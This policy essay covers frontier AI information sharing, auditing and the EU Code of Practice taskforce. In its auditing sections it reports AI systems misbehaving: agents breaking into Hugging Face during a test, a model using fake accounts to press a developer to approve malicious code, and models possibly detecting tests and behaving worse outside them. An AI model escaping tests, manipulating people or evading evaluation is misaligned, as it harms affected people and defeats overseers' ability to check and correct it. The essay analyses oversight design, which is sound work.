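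The recipients are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which they may use what they receive: detecting threats, training models more safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, strengthening safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse and finding weaknesses in their own systems. For example, a company could train its own model on a rival's list of jailbreaks, but it couldn't use the list in a sales pitch.

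These limits work well for vulnerabilities but are harder to enforce for capabilities of concern, because executives can't ignore what they know about a rival's unreleased model when they plan their next launch. The Forum says its legal and technical systems keep the exchange secure, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It doesn't explain who can access the shared material or how it would catch a company that misused it.

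In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had shared material in the agreed categories, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance on "dual-use" prompts, questions about biology or cyber security that could help either a researcher or an attacker. In May it added that the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

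These claims are plausible, since developers have an interest in learning about attacks they may face next. But the Forum gave no figures, and no outsider has confirmed the claims. That November, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, called the details of implementation and use "unclear". The list of permitted uses has since clarified some of these details. The public still can't tell how many warnings members have exchanged, how quickly they did so, or whether any company receives warnings without sharing its own.

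All four companies that confirmed the test escapes of 2026 belong to the Forum. Such an escape appears to fall within the agreement, which covers a model's ability to act by itself. An early warning from one of the four might have led the others to check their own test systems before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but outsiders can't find out whether any of them gave one.

They can't easily tell what the channel is mostly for, either. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report from April 2026, describes the three companies using the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which is often far cheaper than starting from scratch. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, and the Forum declined to comment. The companies say a copied model may lack safeguards, which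 is a fair concern. But American officials estimate that the practice costs US laboratories billions of dollars in profit a year, so the companies would have reason to share this information even if they didn't care about safety.

Governments and auditors do not receive the information that members of the Frontier Model Forum share with each other. A member may brief a government by itself, but the government then learns only what that company chose to say and can't compare it with what the company told its rivals. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring what it could appropriately share with governments, and it also planned to try the arrangement with other frontier developers. In slides for a NIST workshop that month, it said it had no part in mandatory incident reporting.

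### What secrecy costs, and what it buys

When a forum is secret, the public has to rely on its participants' claims that it is useful. A company can cite its attendance as evidence of responsibility even if it said nothing at the meetings. Journalists and academics can't catch errors that all the participants share.

Secrecy also keeps outsiders from learning what the participants learn. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that developers can revise their safety policies when they hear about new capabilities and risks, and that governments and independent experts need detailed knowledge too. A small developer outside the Frontier Model Forum may spend months on a problem that six larger companies have already solved.

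Confidentiality can also harm the regulator. Suppose a company tells officials in confidence that its model has failed a safety test. If they may not use the statement, they know about a danger but can't act on it, and they may look complicit when the failure becomes public. EU competition law offers a solution. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks, the Court of Justice held that national authorities couldn't use certain confidential information from the Commission as evidence, but didn't have to forget it and could treat it as a reason to open their own investigation. Under the same rule, an AI regulator that heard about test results in a meeting could then use its legal powers to request them. Companies will speak a little less freely, but otherwise they could stop an investigation by confessing first.

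The argument for secrecy is that participants won't say anything useful without it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or helping their rivals. The Forum's members would benefit from such protection, but aviation supports their point. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it publishes the reports. If the mistake was unintentional and they report it within ten days, they can usually avoid a penalty. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Pilots have sent in well over a million reports, many of which the authorities would otherwise never have received. An AI forum can't hide a developer's identity in the same way, though, because there are far fewer developers than pilots.

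Evidence from central banking is more mixed. In 1993 members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that transcripts of their meetings existed and would become public after five years. The economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) compared the discussions before and after. Less experienced members came better prepared after the change, but they also conformed more. The study's measure of influence suggested that the better preparation mattered more. Central bankers don't risk a lawsuit for describing the economy, so the result may not carry over to a company admitting a failed test. But it does suggest that a forum can publish more of its general policy discussion than its members will probably want.

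### A workable set of rules

A forum can treat everything that participants say or send as TLP:AMBER+STRICT by default, which means they may share it only with colleagues who need to know. The agenda, the list of organisations present and the decisions should be public from the start. Anyone who wants a stricter label must give one of the reasons in the table.

| Reason | Who receives it at first | Who may relax the rule | Time limit |
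|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | An auditor or regulator, if the forum needs it at all | The owner | None while it stays secret; the owner reconfirms it every year |
| Unpatched weakness | Every developer it affects | The finder and the affected developers together; the reviewer if they disagree | Review after 90 days |
| Hazardous method | Named individuals who are building a safeguard | The source, with a specialist's agreement | None; yearly review of who still needs it |
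| Classified intelligence | People with clearance; everyone else gets a tear-line version | The government that classified it | Set by that government |
| Liability or embarrassment | The forum's members, including any regulator and auditors | The source; the reviewer after the time limit | Six months |

The periods are starting points that members can adjust. The reviewer should be a technically competent outsider who doesn't work for any member and isn't seeking to. FIRST's protocol requires the source's permission for wider sharing, so members should agree in the contract that the reviewer's decision counts as permission in the two cases where the table gives her a say. She should also settle disputes over whether something is a trade secret. The company would have 30 days to justify its claim. If it failed, the regulator and auditors would see the material, but that alone would not make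 it public.

No confidentiality label must stop participants from warning people in immediate danger, reporting wrongdoing where the law protects them, or meeting a legal duty to report an incident. The Frontier Model Forum wants to prevent information sharing from accidentally triggering reporting duties. That is reasonable if it means that a minor anomaly doesn't become reportable just because participants discussed it, but it shouldn't let a company avoid reporting a serious incident by mentioning it at a meeting first.

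The host should publish a summary within about two weeks of each meeting. The EU's AI Office has promised a more limited version for its Signatory Taskforce: it will register meetings and publish high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. A better summary would also record disagreements and each participant's commitments, with deadlines. Once a year, the host could add how many items remain secret for each reason and how many have passed their review date. Members should get two working days to point out any sentence that reveals a secret. The host then removes or rewrites that sentence and publishes the rest on time.

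## Giving auditors a place and access

A developer can follow every confidentiality rule and still give the other participants a wrong account of its model, either to hide something or because it misread its own tests. An auditor who has seen the evidence can confirm or contradict that account in front of everyone.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute and Anthropic agreed that this was the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The improvement may come from better training, or newer models may detect that they are being tested, in which case they may behave just as badly outside tests. Officials who had heard only from Anthropic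 might not have known about the disagreement.

Outside testers also find faults that a company would want to fix. In 2025 CAISI, the American government's AI testing body, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers at first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws, but then combined the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time.

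### What a full audit requires

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for such checks. It defines an audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information. Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, while evaluation means measuring or analysing what a model or company is like.

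They want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft or tampering, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate assessment of one model can miss dangers elsewhere in the company. A company may be using a riskier model internally than the one it shows the auditor. It may change a filter or add a tool the week after the audit. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may still cause harm when software links many of its actions together. And a company with a well-guarded public product may protect the model's weights poorly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards.

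Auditors can't check everything in every case, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). In the table, black-box access means the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access also lets the auditor see part of the model's internal workings, and white-box access lets the auditor see all of them.

| Level | Time | What the auditor gets and does | Feasible? |
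|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, including its written reasoning; can switch some safeguards off; runs its own tests and interviews key staff | Yes, after early pilots |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing use and past incidents; repeats some of the company's tests and interviews staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026, if methods and protection of secrets improved |
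| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models and authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full understanding of systems, hardware and management, enough to detect active deception | Not yet |

Audits at the first two levels can catch mistakes but will probably miss deliberate fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The levels measure how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

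Much of the plan comes from older industries. Boeing's 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their computer systems, show that an auditor can attack a product and still help its maker repair it. Financial auditors have long read highly sensitive records without publishing them, but their field also provides the worst warnings. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting for it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. Brundage and colleagues add that the public tends to think an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less.

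Brundage and colleagues report that in December 2025 most evaluators of AI systems had only the access that ordinary users have. Developers updated their systems without asking evaluators to test again, and some didn't name the evaluators they had used. Few assessments looked at how a company makes decisions. Evaluators worked under confidential contracts drawn up case by case, and developers could substantially influence what evaluators tested, when they tested it and what they published. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at AAL-1.

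Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to gain from more auditing. That is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing they recommend, but not about their description of existing contracts, which they know firsthand. The plan also covers only models whose weights stay private, so it is of limited use for developers that release their weights, such as DeepSeek.

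### Testing by governments and rivals

OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary testing agreements with both CAISI and the British institute. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it said that outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the two government institutes, had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. Early versions are valuable because the company can still change the model and evaluators can see whether a fault appeared during training or only at the end.

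A company can also stop cooperating, as Anthropic reportedly did when it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK's safety testing body. According to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic had given similar American organisations access, and British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

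Anthropic gave no reason. It may have wanted to avoid trouble with the US government, which had temporarily restricted exports of its previous models in June. Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere'ye kapıyı kapattı* notes that every organisation allowed to use Mythos 5.1 was in the United States. The institute had also recently reported bad behaviour by Mythos 5, which could have made Anthropic less willing to cooperate, though no public evidence supports this. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release in the same period, so the arrangement continued, but only with companies that still wanted it.

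Developers have also tested each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's reason for doing so: "no single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone". Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with misuse to a worrying degree, while OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

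A rival developer has the skill and computing power that most evaluators lack, and it has no wish to flatter the company it tests. But testing teaches it about a competitor's product, and two companies that test each other every year may tacitly agree not to be too harsh. The 2025 exchange also covered models already on sale, so its results came too late to inform the decisions to release them. A forum could use such exchanges to improve test methods, but it would need someone else to judge whether a company had kept a promise.

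### What became of the embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei made outside evaluators the first of three steps in his September 2026 essay, ahead of coordination within the industry and between governments. The evaluators would check whether developers were keeping their safety commitments, according to Mondaq. The order makes sense because a company can admit evaluators without asking its rivals, but will be reluctant to slow down unless it can check that they are slowing down too. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised on 12 September to do the same.

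Anthropic chose Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's staff will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying for this itself because it considers the work urgent. Anthropic was also discussing pilots of "elements" of embedded evaluation with METR and other non-profits. The non-profits would use their own money.

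OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it had signed four agreements. It said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House accord, whose deadline for appointing an auditor was then six weeks away.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
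| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Covers less than METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

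Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will stay six weeks from early December and intends to return in 2027 with broader access. Both will see things outsiders rarely see, including unreleased models. Altman had promised employee-level access, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its own access "is not comparable".

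The gap is widest in what the assessors can learn from people. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report, describes Apollo's rules. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, adds that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

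That defence is fair for a first attempt, but what the pilots examine is a bigger problem. Thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was Amodei's stated purpose for embedding anyone. On the AAL scale from Brundage and colleagues, Apollo's pilot has some features of AAL-2 for one kind of risk, but nobody is auditing the company. Goodfire is closer to a contractor than an auditor. A forum told that "four independent assessors are inside OpenAI" should ask which of OpenAI's promises each of them can check.

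### Small evaluators and frightened employees

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If six developers each took a six-person team, the size of Apollo's, they would need 36 specialists at once, and few people in the world can do this work. Funding is growing quickly. CNBC reports that METR received $13.6 million in donations in 2024 and about $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026. But training specialists takes longer than raising money, and developers can pay them more.

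A company that opens a vast archive to a few auditors for a few days gives them less access than it seems to. In the inquiry into OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examined OpenAI's records. They had six days on site over three visits, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they wrote had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Their report was still far more informative than no report would have been, and METR took no payment for it.

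Choosing records at random also lets an evaluator calculate its chance of finding a problem. Suppose the model deceives its testers in one of every 1,000 records of a training run. An evaluator that reads 1,000 records picked at random has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of these cases (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and reading 3,000 raises the chance to 95 per cent. If the developer picks the records, the evaluator can't calculate this chance, however many it reads.

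Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look, and OpenAI's employees now have reason to hesitate before doing so. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

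CNBC reports that both Balesni and Korbak link their dismissals to how they communicated with evaluators. But in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him this reason verbally, without details. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

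OpenAI disputes all of this. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They added that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in their public letter, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI has not said publicly what the three did, and Balesni invited the company to send them specifics.

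Outsiders can't settle who is right. A company must be able to punish an employee who really leaks secrets, and it may have good legal reasons not to describe the offence. But colleagues are affected either way, because they don't know which conversation the company objected to. Balesni said that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. An audit contract should therefore state what employees may tell the auditor and protect anyone who keeps to it. It should also let employees speak to the auditor without a manager finding out.

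### Who should choose and pay

An evaluator that depends on one client has a reason to be lenient. Suppose it earns 40 per cent of its income from a developer, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that contract by 50 percentage points. The report would then cost it, on average, a fifth of its income. Refusing payment, as Transluce has done for its OpenAI pilot, removes that pressure but not the fear of losing access, and it leaves the evaluator reliant on donors.

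#### Pooled funding

Anthropic says money for evaluators should in the long term come from pooled or government sources. With pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators, so a company that disliked a report couldn't cancel the contract. This works only if the developers don't control the fund, since otherwise an evaluator would have to please all of them instead of one. A fund also doesn't guarantee access, because a developer could pay its share and still refuse to show the evaluator its training records.

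#### Accreditation

Under an accreditation scheme, a public body or a professional association decides who is competent and independent enough to audit. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates and a non-profit that would audit the auditors, whose standards would need the government's final approval. They model the non-profit on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. SAFA, a planned industry body, would also certify auditors, but the companies behind it are among those that need auditing.

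Fathom, an American policy non-profit, similarly proposes that governments license independent verification organisations to test whether companies meet safety criteria. It helped draft language for the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large laboratories for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

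He is right about the danger, but a licence doesn't remove it if companies still choose among licensed auditors. Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors, but it doesn't stop competent ones from worrying about losing a client. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies in the United States had official recognition, but the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid them. The official inquiry into the crisis found that agencies later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's had given its top rating in 2006.

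#### Assignment by a third party

The remaining proposal is for someone other than the developer to choose the auditor. Nobody has tried this with AI companies, but the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested it on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the economists assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

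Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. This is the best evidence for any of the three proposals, but the experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from assignment and how much from the fund or the repeated measurements.

AI audits are also harder to check than measurements of factory smoke. A second team can measure the same chimney, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model was deceiving anyone. Gujarat had many auditors with similar skills, but AI evaluators specialize, so a random draw could send an expert in model internals to inspect a company's physical security. An outside body would have to match the auditor to the task and draw at random only where several qualify. The developer could object to an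 auditor on grounds of security or a conflict of interest, but it should have to give its reasons in writing and shouldn't be able to reject one name after another.

The proposals work better together, with accreditation producing a list of auditors, an outside body choosing from it, and a pooled fund paying the auditor. A voluntary forum can start with this arrangement if its members agree to it before anyone knows which auditor they will get or what it will find, but only a law can make a reluctant developer open its files.

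### The auditor's terms in a forum

The table compares Transluce's published terms for its OpenAI pilot with terms that would suit a forum. Transluce deserves credit for publishing its terms, because most such contracts remain secret.

| Choice | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Better terms for a forum |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | OpenAI must approve each staff member | An outside body, with limited objections by the developer |
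| Who pays? | Transluce covers its staff; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace | A pooled fund with fixed terms |
| What does the auditor see? | Selected models, tests, transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on further requests | Whatever the claim under audit requires, including random samples and staff of the auditor's choice |
| Who receives the full report? | A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | The company's board and the regulator, or a safety institute where there is no regulator |
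| What may the auditor publish? | Its own conclusions on released models, after OpenAI has requested redactions | Its conclusions on every model, without secrets, and an account of what it could not see |

Publishing audit findings will cause the most trouble. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, alleging some 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An auditor's report could become evidence in such a case, so OpenAI's lawyers have reason to be careful. Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's article, offer a sensible compromise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

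Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI approved and which it declined. Every forum should copy this rule, since the other participants can learn something from a refusal even if the auditor can't describe the missing material.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to accept. Agents broke into Hugging Face during a test inside the company, and internal use can be dangerous long before a product reaches customers. If such results are too sensitive for the public, the auditor should at least be free to give the forum its conclusion in confidence.

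At the meeting, the auditor should speak after the developer has given its account and give one of three verdicts on each important claim: the evidence supports it, the evidence contradicts it, or the auditor couldn't check it. The third verdict must not be treated as the auditor's failure, or auditors will be tempted to guess. The developer should receive the verdicts a few days before the meeting so that it can correct factual errors, but it shouldn't be able to change the verdicts.

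An auditor that works for several developers also needs rules about what information it may share among them. It can tell the forum that two companies make the same mistake in isolating their models without naming them, though in a group of three developers the others may guess. It should assign separate teams to companies whose unreleased models compete. It should also take no part in deciding how often developers must buy an audit, because it sells audits.

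## Running the meetings: the EU's taskforce, session by session

The EU's Signatory Taskforce is the best-documented forum where frontier developers meet officials. Its members discuss how to apply the EU's Code of Practice. Many kinds of organisation helped draft the Code in 2024 and 2025, but only companies that signed it can join the taskforce.

### Drafting the Code in rounds

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and opened the process online two months later. Developers, companies that build on their models, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics took part, and public bodies from other countries observed. The AI Office chose independent experts to chair four working groups, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to Digital Watch, the criteria for choosing chairs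 included having no financial interests in the outcome. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. They covered how to assess these risks, how to reduce them by technical means, and how companies should manage them internally.

The round on the second draft shows how the process worked. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the drafters published the draft and opened a survey on 19 December 2024. The working groups met in the week of 13 January. Providers had their own workshops with the chairs a week later, and officials from the member states also met the chairs. A plenary ended the round on 27 January, and the chairs published the third draft six weeks later.

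Participants could comment at the meetings or in writing within two weeks. Two weeks is tight for a small organisation, especially when the text arrives just before Christmas. Submissions fell with each round, and the survey on the second draft drew about one response for every three of the nearly 1,000 participants. Some people may have been satisfied or answered jointly with others, and the figures don't show how many ran out of time.

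The drafters changed the Code substantially between rounds. The third draft replaced performance indicators with firmer reporting commitments. It had two commitments for all providers and 16 more for providers of the most advanced models. The final Code has ten commitments on safety and security, partly because the drafters merged some.

The separate workshops for providers were the most disputed part of the process. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained in 2025 that the workshops gave large developers privileged access while others could do little more than vote for questions online. The European Commission justified them by saying that providers would have to follow the Code. That is a good reason to consult providers separately on whether a measure is workable, but not on how much risk the public should accept. These questions are hard to keep apart in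 conversation, so hosts of such workshops should publish what the providers asked for and which requests the drafters accepted.

The Code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May and 23 days before the legal duties it explains began to apply. A convenor planning a similar process should expect the last round to take longest, because participants must then settle the disagreements they could put off in earlier drafts.

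### From a thousand participants to about twenty

| | Drafting the Code | Signatory Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Nearly 1,000, from many kinds of organisation | Companies that signed the Code and chose to join |
| Chair | Independent experts | AI Office |
| Task | Write the rules | Apply them consistently |
| How outsiders contribute | Working groups and surveys | The taskforce may gather their views; the AI Office consults the public separately |

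The smaller group can discuss details that a plenary of a thousand people could not. An engineer can explain why a measure doesn't work on her company's systems, and the AI Office can give all the signatories the same answer. But copyright holders lost their place just as the discussion turned to how companies should respect their rights in practice. The AI Office, which enforces the law, also replaced the independent chairs.

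The format could have included outsiders. Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI*, notes that the taskforce resembles the permanent one under the EU's code on disinformation. Fact-checkers and civil society groups have signed the disinformation code, so they sit on its taskforce alongside the platforms. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that only present or future providers of general-purpose models can sign the AI Code, so a taskforce of its signatories consists entirely of companies.

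The EU has given outsiders places on a separate body, the Advisory Forum, whose commercial and non-commercial members first met in June 2026. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that in November members heard about enforcement and recent incidents, then discussed AI companions or AI agents in small groups. They elected two co-chairs for two years, one from a digital rights organisation and one from a Portuguese software company. The forum gives civil society a regular way to question the AI Office, but it doesn't let anyone challenge a developer's account while the developer is giving it.

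The European Commission's September list has 21 companies that signed the Code, or 22 with xAI, which signed only part of it. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter of 3 February, puts the number at 29. Some of the difference may come from the date of the count, since the Commission's first list, in August 2025, had 26 names and several small firms have since disappeared from it. The Commission also warns that new signatories may not appear immediately, but its list is still the better source. The taskforce is slightly smaller because membership is optional and not all signatories have joined. Meta can't join because it refused to sign.

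### The taskforce's rules

The taskforce's rules of procedure and list of members are in its handbook, the Vademecum. The AI Office must call at least one meeting a year and can call more on its own initiative or when members ask. Members exchange views on how to apply the Code, discuss new research and comment on draft guidance. Their comments don't replace public consultation, so even if a company persuades everyone at a meeting, the AI Office may still decide otherwise.

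The rules also cover consensus, minutes and competition law. Consensus is less of an obstacle here than in a decision-making body, because one member can block a joint opinion but can't stop the AI Office from issuing guidance. The greater danger is that the chair announces agreement when half the members still disagree but have stopped arguing, which is another reason for the minutes to record objections. Competition law matters most when members discuss future models, because a question about risk can easily lead to one about launch dates.

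Members disagreed over how large a majority they should need to invite outside experts. The threshold determines who can keep out an expert they would rather not hear from. Suppose the taskforce has 20 members, seven of which train frontier models. If an invitation needs a simple majority, or 11 votes, the other 13 members can issue it over the objections of all seven frontier developers. If it needs two thirds, or 14 votes, the seven can block it together, and if it needs unanimity, any one company can block it alone.

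A frontier developer has reason to object if firms with no dangerous secrets of their own can bring an outsider into a discussion of its security. But if developers can veto speakers, they can exclude an evaluator who found a fault in their models. The chair could resolve the dispute by inviting speakers itself for an open part of the meeting. Members could still discuss confidential matters after the speaker left, but they couldn't prevent her from presenting her evidence.

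### The meetings of 2026

The taskforce first met on 30 January 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the public announcement to 2 February.

| Meeting | Days since the previous one | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | – | Founding |
| 13 March | 42 | Copyright |
| 27 March | 14 | Pooled risk forecasts; harmful manipulation |
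| 17 July | 112 | Monitoring after release; marginal-risk clauses; web crawlers |

A fifth meeting does not appear to have taken place by 4 December, 140 days after the fourth.

#### Copyright and crawlers

Copyright came up in March and again in July. Developers gather training data with web crawlers, which are programs that collect pages from the internet. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July the AI Office went through the signatories' duty to publish which crawlers they use and how those crawlers respond to such instructions. Signatories must also offer copyright holders automatic notice when this information changes.

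This is a good subject for a taskforce. The duty is already in the Code, a newspaper can't block a crawler whose name it doesn't know, and anyone can check later whether a company has published the information. Publishers would be best placed to find out whether the notices work, so before the next meeting on copyright, the AI Office could ask three of them to sign up for every member's notices and report what arrived.

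#### Harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation, the other subject on 27 March, is much less settled. It means using a model to distort what people believe or do on a large scale, for instance through deception aimed at individuals. It is one of four risks that the Code requires providers of the most advanced models to always assess, along with loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In November the scientific panel, made up of independent experts who advise the AI Office, was still deciding the scope of its work on manipulation. Participants can identify disagreements about how to measure such a risk in a single session, but they can't be expected to produce a test for it.

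#### Monitoring after release

In July the AI Office presented ways to use information about a released model to assess its risks. Tests before release can miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, a test with 10,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. A product with ten million daily conversations would produce about ten cases a day. Somebody would still have to recognise them, and looking for them means analysing what users write, which raises privacy questions.

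Monitoring also works only where the developer can see its model in use, so it doesn't cover copies of open models that people run themselves. Monitoring customers wouldn't have caught the break-in at Hugging Face that same month either, because it happened during a test inside OpenAI. A forum that discusses monitoring should include developers' internal use of their models.

#### Marginal-risk clauses

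The July meeting also dealt with a more contentious matter, the marginal-risk clauses in some companies' safety frameworks. These clauses let a company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, allows this if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and then announce the adjustment.

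The argument for such clauses is that withholding a model achieves little if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, but the clauses also let small additions to risk accumulate. Suppose the first dangerous model raises the yearly chance of a disaster by 1 percentage point and each later one adds 0.3 points. Five later companies that each accept any addition below 0.5 points could all release their models, adding 1.5 points in total, more than the first model did.

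The AI Office told members to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. That is sensible, but the hardest question is still how a company can show that a rival's model is dangerous when it can't inspect the rival's tests. The AI Office is better placed to make the comparison because it can demand evidence from both companies. It should ask each company separately, because if members told each other at a meeting which safeguards they would drop in response to a rival, they would encourage the race that the clauses are supposed to address.

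### One proposal from question to guidance

The proposal on risk forecasts started from a gap in the Code. Providers of the most advanced models must estimate when a model will exceed the highest risk level any of their existing models has reached. They may consider forecasts made with other providers, but the Code doesn't set up a way to make these joint forecasts.

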